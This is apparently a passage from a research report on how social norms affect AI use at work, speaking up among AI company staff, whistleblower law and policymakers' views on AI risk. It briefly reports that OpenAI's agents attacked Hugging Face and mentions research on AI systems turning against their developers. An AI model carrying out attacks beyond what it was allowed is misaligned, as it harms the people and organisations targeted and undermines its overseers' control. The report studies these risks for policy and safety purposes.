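A separate meta-analysis looks more favourable to norm messages. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) cites work by Bergquist and colleagues covering more than 430 studies, in which interventions increased environmentally friendly behaviour by 2 to 12 percentage points. Financial incentives and comparisons with other people worked best, and education and feedback worked least. But Bergquist and colleagues pooled earlier meta-analyses, so any publication bias in those could carry over to their results.

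Large field trials are a better guide to what a campaign can expect, because a trial with hundreds of thousands of households is likely to be published whatever it finds. The energy reports cut electricity use by about 2%, and the nudges in the American trials that Chater and Loewenstein cite increased the intended behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The Saudi results show that much larger effects are possible, but a campaign probably won't achieve them.

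### When using AI is the norm

For people who use AI at work, the existing norm could create risk. *Would I regret being different?*, the experiment set in an imaginary consulting firm, had 245 people in Britain rate their regret about a failed report on a scale from 1 to 5. In the story, they had either used an AI tool or asked a senior analyst. The averages below combine the groups who learned about colleagues with those who learned about the boss.

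| What others at the firm usually did | Regret after using AI | Regret after asking the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the analyst | 4.32 | 3.19 |
| Used AI | 3.90 | 3.25 |

People regretted using AI more than they regretted asking the analyst in both cases, but the gap was smaller when AI was the norm. Whether the norm came from colleagues or the boss made no significant difference. Participants didn't choose how to write the report, so the experiment can't show whether the norm would have led more of them to use AI.

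The researchers see a norm of using AI as a possible remedy for people's unjustified reluctance to rely on it. The same result might worry someone concerned about risk. An employee who regrets a bad report has a reason to be more careful with the next one, but she may feel less need to check the tool's work if she can tell herself that everyone uses it. This is an inference, because the experiment ended before anyone wrote another report.

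The same paper cites a 2018 study by Alexander and colleagues in which seeing others use an algorithm increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was. Telling employees that most of their colleagues use a system could therefore persuade them to rely on it even if it makes frequent mistakes.

*AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioural science to policy, describes how such a norm might become permanent. The team thinks people begin by using AI for small tasks such as drafting emails, form a habit, and then move on to more important decisions without checking more carefully. Employers build procedures around these habits, and changing them becomes expensive. The team compares this to the QWERTY keyboard, which people still use although more efficient layouts exist.

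The team cites a survey of 319 office workers in which those who trusted AI more reported thinking less critically about its answers. This is only a correlation, and people with easier tasks may both trust AI more and need to think less. But the result is consistent with the worry that a norm of trusting AI leads people to check its answers less.

### When admitting it carries a penalty

A norm against using AI can also increase risk if people respond by hiding their AI use. In four experiments with more than 4,000 participants, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found that people correctly expected others to think less of them for using AI at work. Participants imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary software tool. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to see them as lazier and less competent, and were less willing to tell their managers and colleagues about the tool. Other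 participants did judge employees who got help from AI to be lazier and less competent than those who got help from other sources.

In a hiring experiment, people who rarely used AI preferred candidates who didn't use it, while frequent users preferred candidates who did. The penalty for using AI also shrank when AI was clearly useful for the job. People may therefore have less reason to hide their use of AI as it becomes more common at work.

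The Behavioural Insights Team describes a similar effect in everyday messages. AI help made messages more positive in tone, but recipients trusted the sender less when they suspected that AI had written a reply, even if the words were the same. Senders therefore have a reason to hide the help, even if it improved the message.

Hiding AI use makes several risk-reduction measures harder. A manager who thinks an employee wrote a legal summary herself will look for the mistakes people usually make, and may not check whether the cited cases exist. An employee who finds that a chatbot has invented a case can't report the fault without admitting that she used the chatbot. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, many employees bring their own AI tools to work without permission, so reporting a fault could also mean admitting they broke company rules.

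Hidden use of AI also leads people to misjudge how common it is. If half of an office uses AI secretly, each of them may think she is almost alone, which is another case of pluralistic ignorance. A survey that revealed the true figure might make people more open about their use, but the other half would also learn that using AI is normal, and some of them might start.

An employer could avoid this trade-off by publicising a norm about how people use AI rather than whether they use it. For example, the message "Most people here say when they have used AI, and check what it produced" encourages disclosure without giving people a reason to trust the system more. The message would have to be true, so where people hide their AI use, the employer may first have to make it safe to disclose.

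### Checking, reporting and leaving

Few researchers have tested whether norm messages lead AI users to behave more safely. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* comes closest to testing whether they lead people to check a chatbot's advice, because it measures whether people resist bad advice. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a norm message makes people more likely to disclose their use of AI at work, report a fault or stop using a product they consider unsafe.

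Many AI companies tell users to verify answers, but the Behavioural Insights Team knew of no test of whether these disclaimers work. Researchers have tested more forceful designs, which make people give their own answer first or wait before they see the AI's. People accepted wrong answers less often with these designs, but they weren't more accurate overall and often found the designs took more effort. A norm message that made users suspicious of everything could also reduce how often they accept wrong answers without making them more accurate overall.

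The closest evidence on leaving a product comes from an experiment in which Brodeur and colleagues gave 2,142 US adults either no text or a short text about AI's environmental benefits or costs. The negative text, which compared AI's energy use to that of whole countries, made people say they would use AI less and increased their support for regulating AI companies. It had no clear effect on whether they would buy a premium chatbot subscription or cancel one, but only 397 participants had a subscription, so the study could easily have missed an effect on cancelling. The text gave facts about AI and didn't mention what other people were doing, so the experiment tested the effect of information rather than norms.

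The consumer boycotts of 2026 can't fill this gap by themselves. A wave of cancellations doesn't show whether people left because others were leaving or because of the news that started the boycott, and some may have returned a month later. Boycotts depend heavily on norms. One cancelled subscription hardly affects a large company, so a customer has little reason to leave unless she expects many others to do the same. Organisers can create that expectation by publishing a running total, but a low total tells customers that almost everyone has stayed. A platform could avoid this problem by asking customers to pledge to leave only once 100,000 others had pledged, and its records would show how many people were willing to leave if enough others joined them.

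No AI study appears to have measured the effect of a norm message after a delay. *Would I regret being different?* measured regret within minutes, and the surveys at the Harvard event on extinction risk also measured only immediate change. The political speeches that Battiston and colleagues tested had no detectable effect on policy preferences two months later, and the energy trials suggest the same would be true of a single letter. The Behavioural Insights Team has called for long-term randomised trials in real products. In 2025 it thought the following 6 to 18 months would be decisive for the habits people form with AI, and much of that time has passed.

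## Norms among the staff of AI companies

An engineer at an AI company who keeps quiet about a failed safety test may help release a dangerous model to millions of people. Few people are in that position. The companies that build the most advanced models have thousands of technical staff, and many of them know one another or have worked for more than one of these companies. Their careers depend on the colleagues who review their work, the managers who promote them and the former coworkers who may later hire them.

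Staff also have unusual influence over their employers. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that companies fear their staff will conclude "they're the bad guys", because this would make it harder to hire and keep the people they need.

An engineer at an AI company can use her influence in several ways. Raising a concern in a meeting carries the least risk for her, but only the people in the room hear it. Managers usually decide whether to delay a release, and their decision depends on whether they expect their teams to accept the delay or resent it. Reporting a problem to a regulator or a journalist may break her contract. By signing a public statement, she lets staff at every company know her position. Resigning gets the most attention but ends her say in what the company does. The norms for each action can differ. A company might welcome objections in meetings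 but treat anyone who talks to the press as a traitor. Similarly, employees who sign a public statement wouldn't necessarily delay a release.

### Three staff letters

In April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen people resigned. In June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The employees were worried about AI being used in war rather than about losing control of it, but they showed that staff could openly oppose their employer and win. The victory didn't last, since Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025.

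Six years after Maven, far fewer people were willing to criticise AI companies over safety. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to The Hill, six of them stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter said that confidentiality agreements prevented staff from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies responsible. It asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to support "a culture of open criticism".

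*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, attracted many more signatories. It argues that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied the list of signatories that day, when it had 1,134 names, including 533 people who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total later reached 1,386.

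The rise from 13 signatories to over a thousand may overstate how much the norm changed, because the two letters asked for very different things. Right to Warn criticised the signatories' own employers, whereas *Pacing the Frontier* asks a government to act, and some of the employers helped to promote it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, so Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their boss. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes supportive statements from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Meta declined to comment.

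Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, or 24%, withheld their names. Some may value their privacy, but others may have doubted that their managers or future employers would approve.

The letter's wording also made it easy for people with different views to sign. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it asks for preparations, not an immediate slowdown, and avoids spelling out how bad the risks might be. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how much the signatories disagree. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. A norm message saying that "over a thousand AI employees want to slow down AI" would therefore misreport the letter.

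John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public list of signatures comes closer to creating common knowledge than a poll that each engineer reads alone. This could matter a lot if staff have thresholds of the kind Granovetter described.

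### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, signed the letter by name. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he announced his resignation and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

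According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon resigned after four months, two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up these shares makes his warning more credible than a signature, which requires little sacrifice. But he still owned OpenAI equity, and someone four months into a job may find it easier to leave than someone with years of friendships and unvested shares there. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared that competition would eventually force it to.

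Anthropic employees reacted in a group chat quoted in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). One wrote, "It’s what we’ve all been saying." Another wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public". These employees already knew they agreed with one another, so pluralistic ignorance hadn't kept them quiet in public. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told the newspaper that people had been scared of seeming too alarmist or extreme. If so, they may have misjudged how outsiders would react, as Soares argues people in AI policy do. But a group chat about AI safety mostly attracts people who worry about it, so an employee outside the chat could still have believed that she was the only worried person on her team.

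Leahy called the outpouring that followed "a bit of a dam break". The newspaper's named examples from inside the companies don't fully support this, because all three people had already spoken out. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade, Julie Steele of OpenAI said companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind worried that AI would "kill us all". All three had signed the July letter under their own names, and since 2019 Hubinger had been publishing research on how AI systems could turn against their developers. They may, however, have been speaking more bluntly in September.

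Some staff began to organise. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged people who remain at AI companies to ask how they can use their leverage. Her advice addresses a drawback of resigning in protest, which is that if the most worried people leave, those who remain have fewer allies in later arguments about releases.

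### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI had started to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thinks even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided companies use the time to make their systems safer. He proposed three steps:

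1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

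The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects the replies. Altman agreed and promised to give evaluators the same access, adding that companies needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft were also supportive. David Sacks, a frequent critic of Amodei, asked why companies needed government help to stop something they could already stop. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by any other name".

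The second step will work only if companies form the expectations of one another that Bicchieri describes. That week, Altman told OpenAI staff he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had widely recognised safety standards. Public statements by several chief executives could help create these expectations, but not about competitors who haven't joined them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Trump administration rejects a pause because it believes China wouldn't pause.

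Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of human extinction at about one half, doubts that coordination is the real problem. He thinks companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another and could stop unilaterally. If he is right, executives who say "we would slow down if others did" are describing a preference they haven't acted on, and staff shouldn't treat what they say as evidence that the company will accept delays.

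### Has the norm changed?

It has probably become more acceptable for AI staff to say publicly that progress is too fast. In 2024, no one still working at OpenAI signed the Right to Warn letter by name. By September 2026, employees of several companies were warning of extinction under their own names. The letters don't show whether staff are now more willing to object to a particular release, or managers more willing to delay one.

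The signatories chose to sign, so they are not a representative sample of staff, and nobody knows how many colleagues saw the letter and declined. Google's 191 signatories are a tiny fraction of its workforce of well over 100,000, although far fewer of its employees work on advanced AI. Nearly half of all signatories came from Anthropic, which has always presented itself as the cautious company.

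A few people also account for much of the public comment. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, for example, signed both Right to Warn and *Pacing the Frontier*. He also put the chance of extinction at 10% or more in one of the nonprofit Palisade Research's interviews with 12 current and former staff. Palisade itself warned that the interviewees are not representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found them through its contacts, and people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

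Events may explain the change better than norms do. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack about a week before the letter came out. An engineer might have signed because she learned something new about AI rather than about her colleagues, which would support the information view. Both explanations could also be true, since everyone in the industry heard about the attack at the same time and could guess that others were alarmed. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have needed to ask staff about the risk and about their colleagues' views before and after the attack.

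Executives' motives are harder still to interpret. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead might like a slowdown that makes it harder for others to catch up. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had accused AI companies of stressing security dangers because they planned to sell security products. But a company about to seek investors has obvious reasons not to emphasize the chance that its industry will kill everyone. These interests make the warnings weak evidence of a change in norms, though the warnings could still be true. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic and OpenAI let in outside evaluators and kept them after an embarrassing report.

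Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes the movement inside the companies as led by elite researchers. Losing these researchers would hurt the companies more than losing other staff. A recruiter or a junior engineer may not have the same freedom to speak.

### The survey nobody has published

An anonymous survey could answer much of this. It would ask staff whether they support a specific safety measure, such as delaying a release until the company has finished its tests. It would also ask what share of their colleagues they think support the measure, and whether they would say so in a meeting. With invented numbers, the results might look like one of these rows:

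| Support the delay | Average guess about colleagues | Would say so in a meeting | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 45% | 30% | Staff misjudge one another, so publishing the result could help |
| 80% | 78% | 30% | Staff know they agree but fear the consequences, so they need protection |
| 35% | 40% | 30% | Most staff don't want the delay, so a norm message would reveal opposition |

The public letters are compatible with all three cases in the table. If a company publicised its survey, it would tell people what they already know in the second case, and discourage the minority who want the delay in the third.

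No published survey appears to cover both AI company staff's own views and what they think their colleagues believe. *Broad Expert Consensus for Many AGI Safety and Governance Practices*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reports overwhelming support for practices such as outside audits and risk assessments before release. But its 51 respondents included academics and people from civil society as well as AI company staff, and the survey covered only respondents' own views.

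The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and Coventry University have designed an anonymous survey for employees of six leading AI companies. It asks about concerns that staff could raise, barriers to speaking up and the channels available to them. The answers could show how much staff fear retaliation, but not whether they misjudge their colleagues' views, unless the survey also asked them to estimate those views. Participation is also voluntary, and every question is optional, including which company the respondent works for.

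A better sample would require the companies' cooperation, since an independent organisation would need a staff list from which to invite people at random.

### What gets people to speak up

The evidence here comes from outside AI, because hospitals and airlines have studied this problem for decades. The psychologist Amy Edmondson calls a team psychologically safe if its members share the belief that they can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a superior. Her study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), found that members of safer teams did more to learn from mistakes, for example by asking for feedback and discussing errors. This is a correlation, and handling mistakes well may make teams feel safer.

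In an earlier study, she expected hospital units with better teamwork to make fewer medication errors, but they had higher recorded error rates. She attributed this to staff in those units being more willing to report errors. If the same happens in AI, a company that reports many incidents could be safer than one that reports none. A regulator or newspaper that ranks companies by their number of incidents would then discourage reporting.

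Leaders seem to have a large influence on whether people speak up. In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014), Barzallo Salazar and colleagues had 55 medical students assist a surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged a randomly assigned group of them to speak up and discouraged the others. He later told every student to do something clearly wrong. Of those he had encouraged, 82% questioned the instruction, compared with 30% of those he had discouraged.

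That is a very large difference for a few sentences to make, but the study had no neutral group, so we can't tell how much came from the encouragement and how much from the discouragement. The students also had less at stake than an engineer whose objection delays a product worth billions of dollars. Still, the result suggests that an AI company should pay attention to what managers say at the start of a release meeting, since an executive who signs a letter to the US government hasn't told engineers that they may delay a launch.

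Teaching people to speak up may have little effect. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned practising anaesthetists to take a workshop on challenging colleagues either before or after a simulated operation. Those who took it first spoke up no more than the others. Perhaps the anaesthetists already knew how to object but were held back by what they expected to happen if they did.

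Some programmes change the rules about who may object. In a Michigan project, more than 100 intensive care units adopted a short checklist for inserting catheters into large veins and gave nurses the authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) found that the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months. The project had no control group and also included training and regular feedback, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the nurses' authority. When English hospitals tried a similar programme, infections also fell in units that hadn't started it yet.

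Nurses' authority to stop a procedure is an attractive model for AI companies. A nurse who stops a procedure because the rules require it doesn't have to seem brave or difficult. An AI company could likewise let any member of a testing team halt a release when a test on an agreed list has not been done. Engineers would then no longer have to justify stopping, because managers would have to justify going ahead.

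Aviation offers an example of reporting without punishment. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which cannot fine anyone and removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person filed a report within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. People have filed more than two million reports. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s for many reasons, so nobody can say how many lives the system saved. But it shows that many professionals will report their own mistakes when they trust the recipient and have something to gain.

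AI companies' own reporting channels often lack that independence. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. The outside evaluators in Amodei's plan could receive reports instead, though they might hesitate to pass on damaging ones if a company can end their access.

### Contracts, equity and the law

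Correcting an engineer's false belief about what colleagues think can't help if the engineer is right to expect punishment for speaking out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked about $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. AIWI puts that equity at 85% of his family's net worth. A survey showing that every colleague agreed with him would not have protected the equity.

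OpenAI abandoned the policy after journalists reported on it. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, the law would have given Kokotajlo little help. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worry AI staff aren't illegal.

Newer laws fill part of this gap. The Information reports that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both contain protections for AI staff, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have lobbied against laws with such protections. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also protect current and former staff and contractors who report a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. The bill dates from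 May 2025, and Congress had not passed it by early November 2026.

Even this bill might not have helped Coxon much. He had no specific failure at Anthropic to report, and he suffered no retaliation, since he lost his shares by choosing to leave. Laws like this are more useful to an engineer who has seen a company ignore a failed test than to one who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objection and gave another reason, which she disputes. Even if OpenAI's account is true, staff who suspect retaliation may conclude that people who object risk being fired. Koch, who campaigns for whistleblower protections, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police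 themselves* (2026) that later firings at OpenAI show the danger of letting companies regulate themselves.

The law can't prevent all the harm that employees risk by speaking up. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns because they feared damage to their reputation. Even if a court orders a company to rehire an engineer, it can't make her old team trust her or include her socially. A norm message saying that colleagues respect people who speak up could help, if it is true.

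Legal protection probably needs to come first in companies where staff have good reason to fear for their jobs or shares. A manager who encourages staff to object in a company that fires objectors would be putting them at risk. Once staff are reasonably safe, a survey or a manager's encouragement has a better chance of working, and the law may also help staff see speaking up as legitimate. But staff also need to know what protection they have. When AIWI began a campaign on this in 2025, five of the six companies it examined had not published their whistleblowing policies.

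## Norms among policymakers

A senator deciding whether to support an AI safety bill has to consider both her constituents, who can vote her out, and her colleagues, who can ignore her bill or make her feel foolish for proposing it. Each group has its own injunctive norm, and she can misjudge either. Political scientists have studied how well politicians know what voters want, though apparently not on AI. There is less research on what politicians think their colleagues consider respectable, so the evidence comes mainly from a British campaign and recent events in Congress.

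### What politicians think voters want

*Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) draws on surveys from 2012 and 2014 in which 3,765 politicians estimated their constituents' opinions on nine issues. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans accounted for much of the error. Republicans and Democrats from the same district also gave different estimates, so the gap between the parties didn't just reflect different constituents. Republican citizens were especially likely to contact politicians in those years, and Broockman and Skovron suspect that this distorted politicians' picture of public opinion.

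A legislator who overestimates how conservative voters are would probably underestimate support for AI safety standards, since conservatives are usually warier of regulating business. But if the error depends on who contacts legislators, an office that receives hundreds of emails about human extinction might overestimate how many voters want a pause.

Members of Congress rely on their staff to tell them what voters want, and staff make similar mistakes. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) found that senior congressional staff misjudged constituents' opinions on issues such as the minimum wage and repealing the Affordable Care Act. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for information made larger errors. This is a correlation, and staff who already lean conservative may choose to meet those groups. Still,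 the meetings could plausibly mislead staff who hear from far more companies than consumer groups.

That ratio is close to the truth for AI in Britain. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza counted the AI meetings that British ministers disclosed between late 2024 and the end of 2025. At the technology department, meetings with industry outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry groups together had 28. The count comes from people who collaborate with the campaign group ControlAI, but it is based on official records. It doesn't show what the ministers concluded about public opinion.

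People who advise politicians can make a different mistake by assuming that the public shares their views. The Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public* describes a large false consensus effect of this kind among elites, which appeared however the research team divided the data. An AI policy specialist who fears extinction may therefore overestimate how many voters share that fear, while one who thinks regulation would be a disaster may assume that voters agree. A senator who consults both could get confident but contradictory accounts of public opinion.

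### Does correcting the mistake change anything?

In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) tested this question on real votes. In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's governor called a special session of the legislature to consider his spending proposals. The researchers surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent a randomly selected half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents' opinions than those who received nothing.

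The experiment is unusually valuable because it measured what legislators did, but the New Mexico House has only 70 members, so a few votes could make a large difference to the findings. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, pointed out that some legislators who received the results may have shared them with colleagues who had not, which would make the two groups behave more alike and hide part of the effect. His analysis suggested that the true effect was almost twice as large, but two years later he reported that a coding error had made his results incorrect.

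A larger project had much more discouraging results. In two field experiments, Kalla and Porter (2021, *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*) invited 2,346 sitting legislators to look at an online summary of their constituents' opinions. Only 11% did so, despite repeated attempts to reach them. Those who looked were no more accurate afterwards about what their constituents thought.

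Low attention by itself would have ruined most campaigns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poll changes the vote of one in five legislators who read it. If everyone reads it, 20% of votes change. If 11% read it, the figure is

0.11 × 0.20 = 0.022, or 2.2%

But low attention can't explain why the legislators who did look learned nothing. One possibility is that Kalla and Porter's summary covered well-known issues on which legislators had long-standing beliefs, often tied to their party's position. In New Mexico, the poll covered particular spending proposals that few people had thought about. Legislators were about to vote on them, so they had an immediate use for the information, and they had little reason to distrust it. The two projects also measured different things. A legislator might follow a poll in one vote but be unable to repeat its figures to a researcher months later. These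 explanations are plausible, but no experiment has tested them separately.

Beliefs about the other party's voters may be easier to change. Druckman, Kang and colleagues found that state legislators greatly overestimated how many of the other party's voters supported breaking democratic rules (*Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators’ support for undemocratic practices*). Legislators who learned the true figures expressed less support for such practices themselves. They answered in the same survey that gave them the figures, so the study doesn't show whether they behaved differently later.

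An AI audit bill has more in common with New Mexico's spending proposals than with gun control or abortion, because it is new and specific. To copy Butler and Nickerson, a campaigner would give each legislator a poll of her own district shortly before a vote, which is expensive. Their survey had about 150 respondents per New Mexico House district, for a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 8 points. Matching that in all 435 US House districts would require about 66,000 respondents. National polls on AI usually have between 1,000 and 2,000, and a senator can dismiss them by saying that her state is different.

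### What officials know about AI

Officials may also ignore AI because they know little about it. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff worked with a think tank to test two ways of getting officials' attention. They emailed more than 7,300 American state legislators, nearly all of them. Some emails contained expert information about AI, some told a story, and others were plain emails for comparison. The researchers measured engagement mainly by whether anyone clicked on the links. Expert information and stories both increased engagement by about the same amount.

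This is one of the few field experiments on policymakers and AI, and its sample is very large. But a click shows only that something caught someone's attention. The person who clicked might have been an intern, or a legislator looking for arguments against regulation. Some email security programs also open links automatically, though random assignment should spread those false clicks evenly across the groups. Researchers would have to track the recipients' votes and the bills they sponsored to find out whether the emails affected policy. The emails also didn't report how many colleagues or constituents supported a measure, so the experiment tested information and storytelling, not norm messages.

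Surveys by Sophia Hatz and colleagues show how quickly officials' opinions can change without a norm campaign. Among local officials in the United States, support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and Republican officials moved from minority to majority support. This 18-point rise is far larger than the effect of any norm message on policy support in the climate trials. It probably had more to do with the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys, and the news coverage that followed, than with anything officials learned about one another, although the surveys can't prove that. Many officials also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

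The figures are three years old, and there doesn't appear to be a later wave. More recent evidence comes from which statements politicians are willing to sign. According to lgonza, the American congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI as of late 2024.

### ControlAI in the British Parliament

To change that, ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians individually in December 2024. It approached them without an introduction, offered a briefing on extinction risk, and then invited them to sign a public statement. About three staff did this work. By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 from the House of Commons or the House of Lords and 32 from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI's own website gives the total only as more than 100.

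Of the politicians who met ControlAI before supporting the campaign, 48.5% went on to sign. This is high for a request about human extinction, but politicians who agree to meet are probably more interested than those who don't. The rate also excludes politicians who signed without a meeting, who are the most likely to have signed because a colleague had.

ControlAI wants to ban superintelligence, but the statement is milder and doesn't mention a ban. It notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI for science and medicine, but warns that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

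The mention of a promise also makes it easier for a Labour MP to sign. Labour's election manifesto had pledged binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", so the MP is asking her own government to keep its word. The signatories include several people whom other politicians are likely to respect, such as the former defence secretary Des Browne and Viscount Camrose, a Conservative who was once minister for AI. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that by July 2026 Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading the push. If Paluck and colleagues' findings about influential pupils carry over to Parliament, these names could do more than the total number of signatories to make the subject respectable.

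The pace of signing gives no sign that early signatures set off a cascade of later ones. In Granovetter's threshold model, recruitment often speeds up because each new signature persuades people who were waiting for others to sign first. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported more than 100 signatories in December 2025, after about a year, which is at least eight a month. Over the next five months the total grew by at most 25, or five a month. This slowdown doesn't rule out influence between colleagues. ControlAI was also expanding its work in Canada and Germany during this period, and it may already have reached the most sympathetic politicians.

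The briefings also combine information with a norm message. A politician hears why superintelligence might be dangerous and learns that dozens of colleagues have signed. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reports that, according to ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, most of the lawmakers had not heard of superintelligence. If so, the information would matter more than the norm message. ControlAI could test this by showing the list of signatories to a random half of the politicians it briefs.

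#### From signatures to law

No law had followed by the autumn of 2026. In March, a cross-party group of MPs proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government rejected the idea of such a "kill switch". In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Its second reading was due on 13 November, but Mondaq expected the bill to make little further progress because the government didn't support it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that Parliament gives bills from individual members so little time that very few become law.

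lgonza concludes that ControlAI's outreach is among the fastest and most efficient campaigns in recent British politics. This is a fair description of how quickly it collected signatures, though the post compares it with only eight campaigns. One of those, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, shows what it can take to get a law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined in, and 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed a motion for a climate law. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began. ControlAI has the signatures of roughly 7% of MPs. It also asked them for a firmer commitment on a much less familiar subject, so the totals aren't directly comparable.

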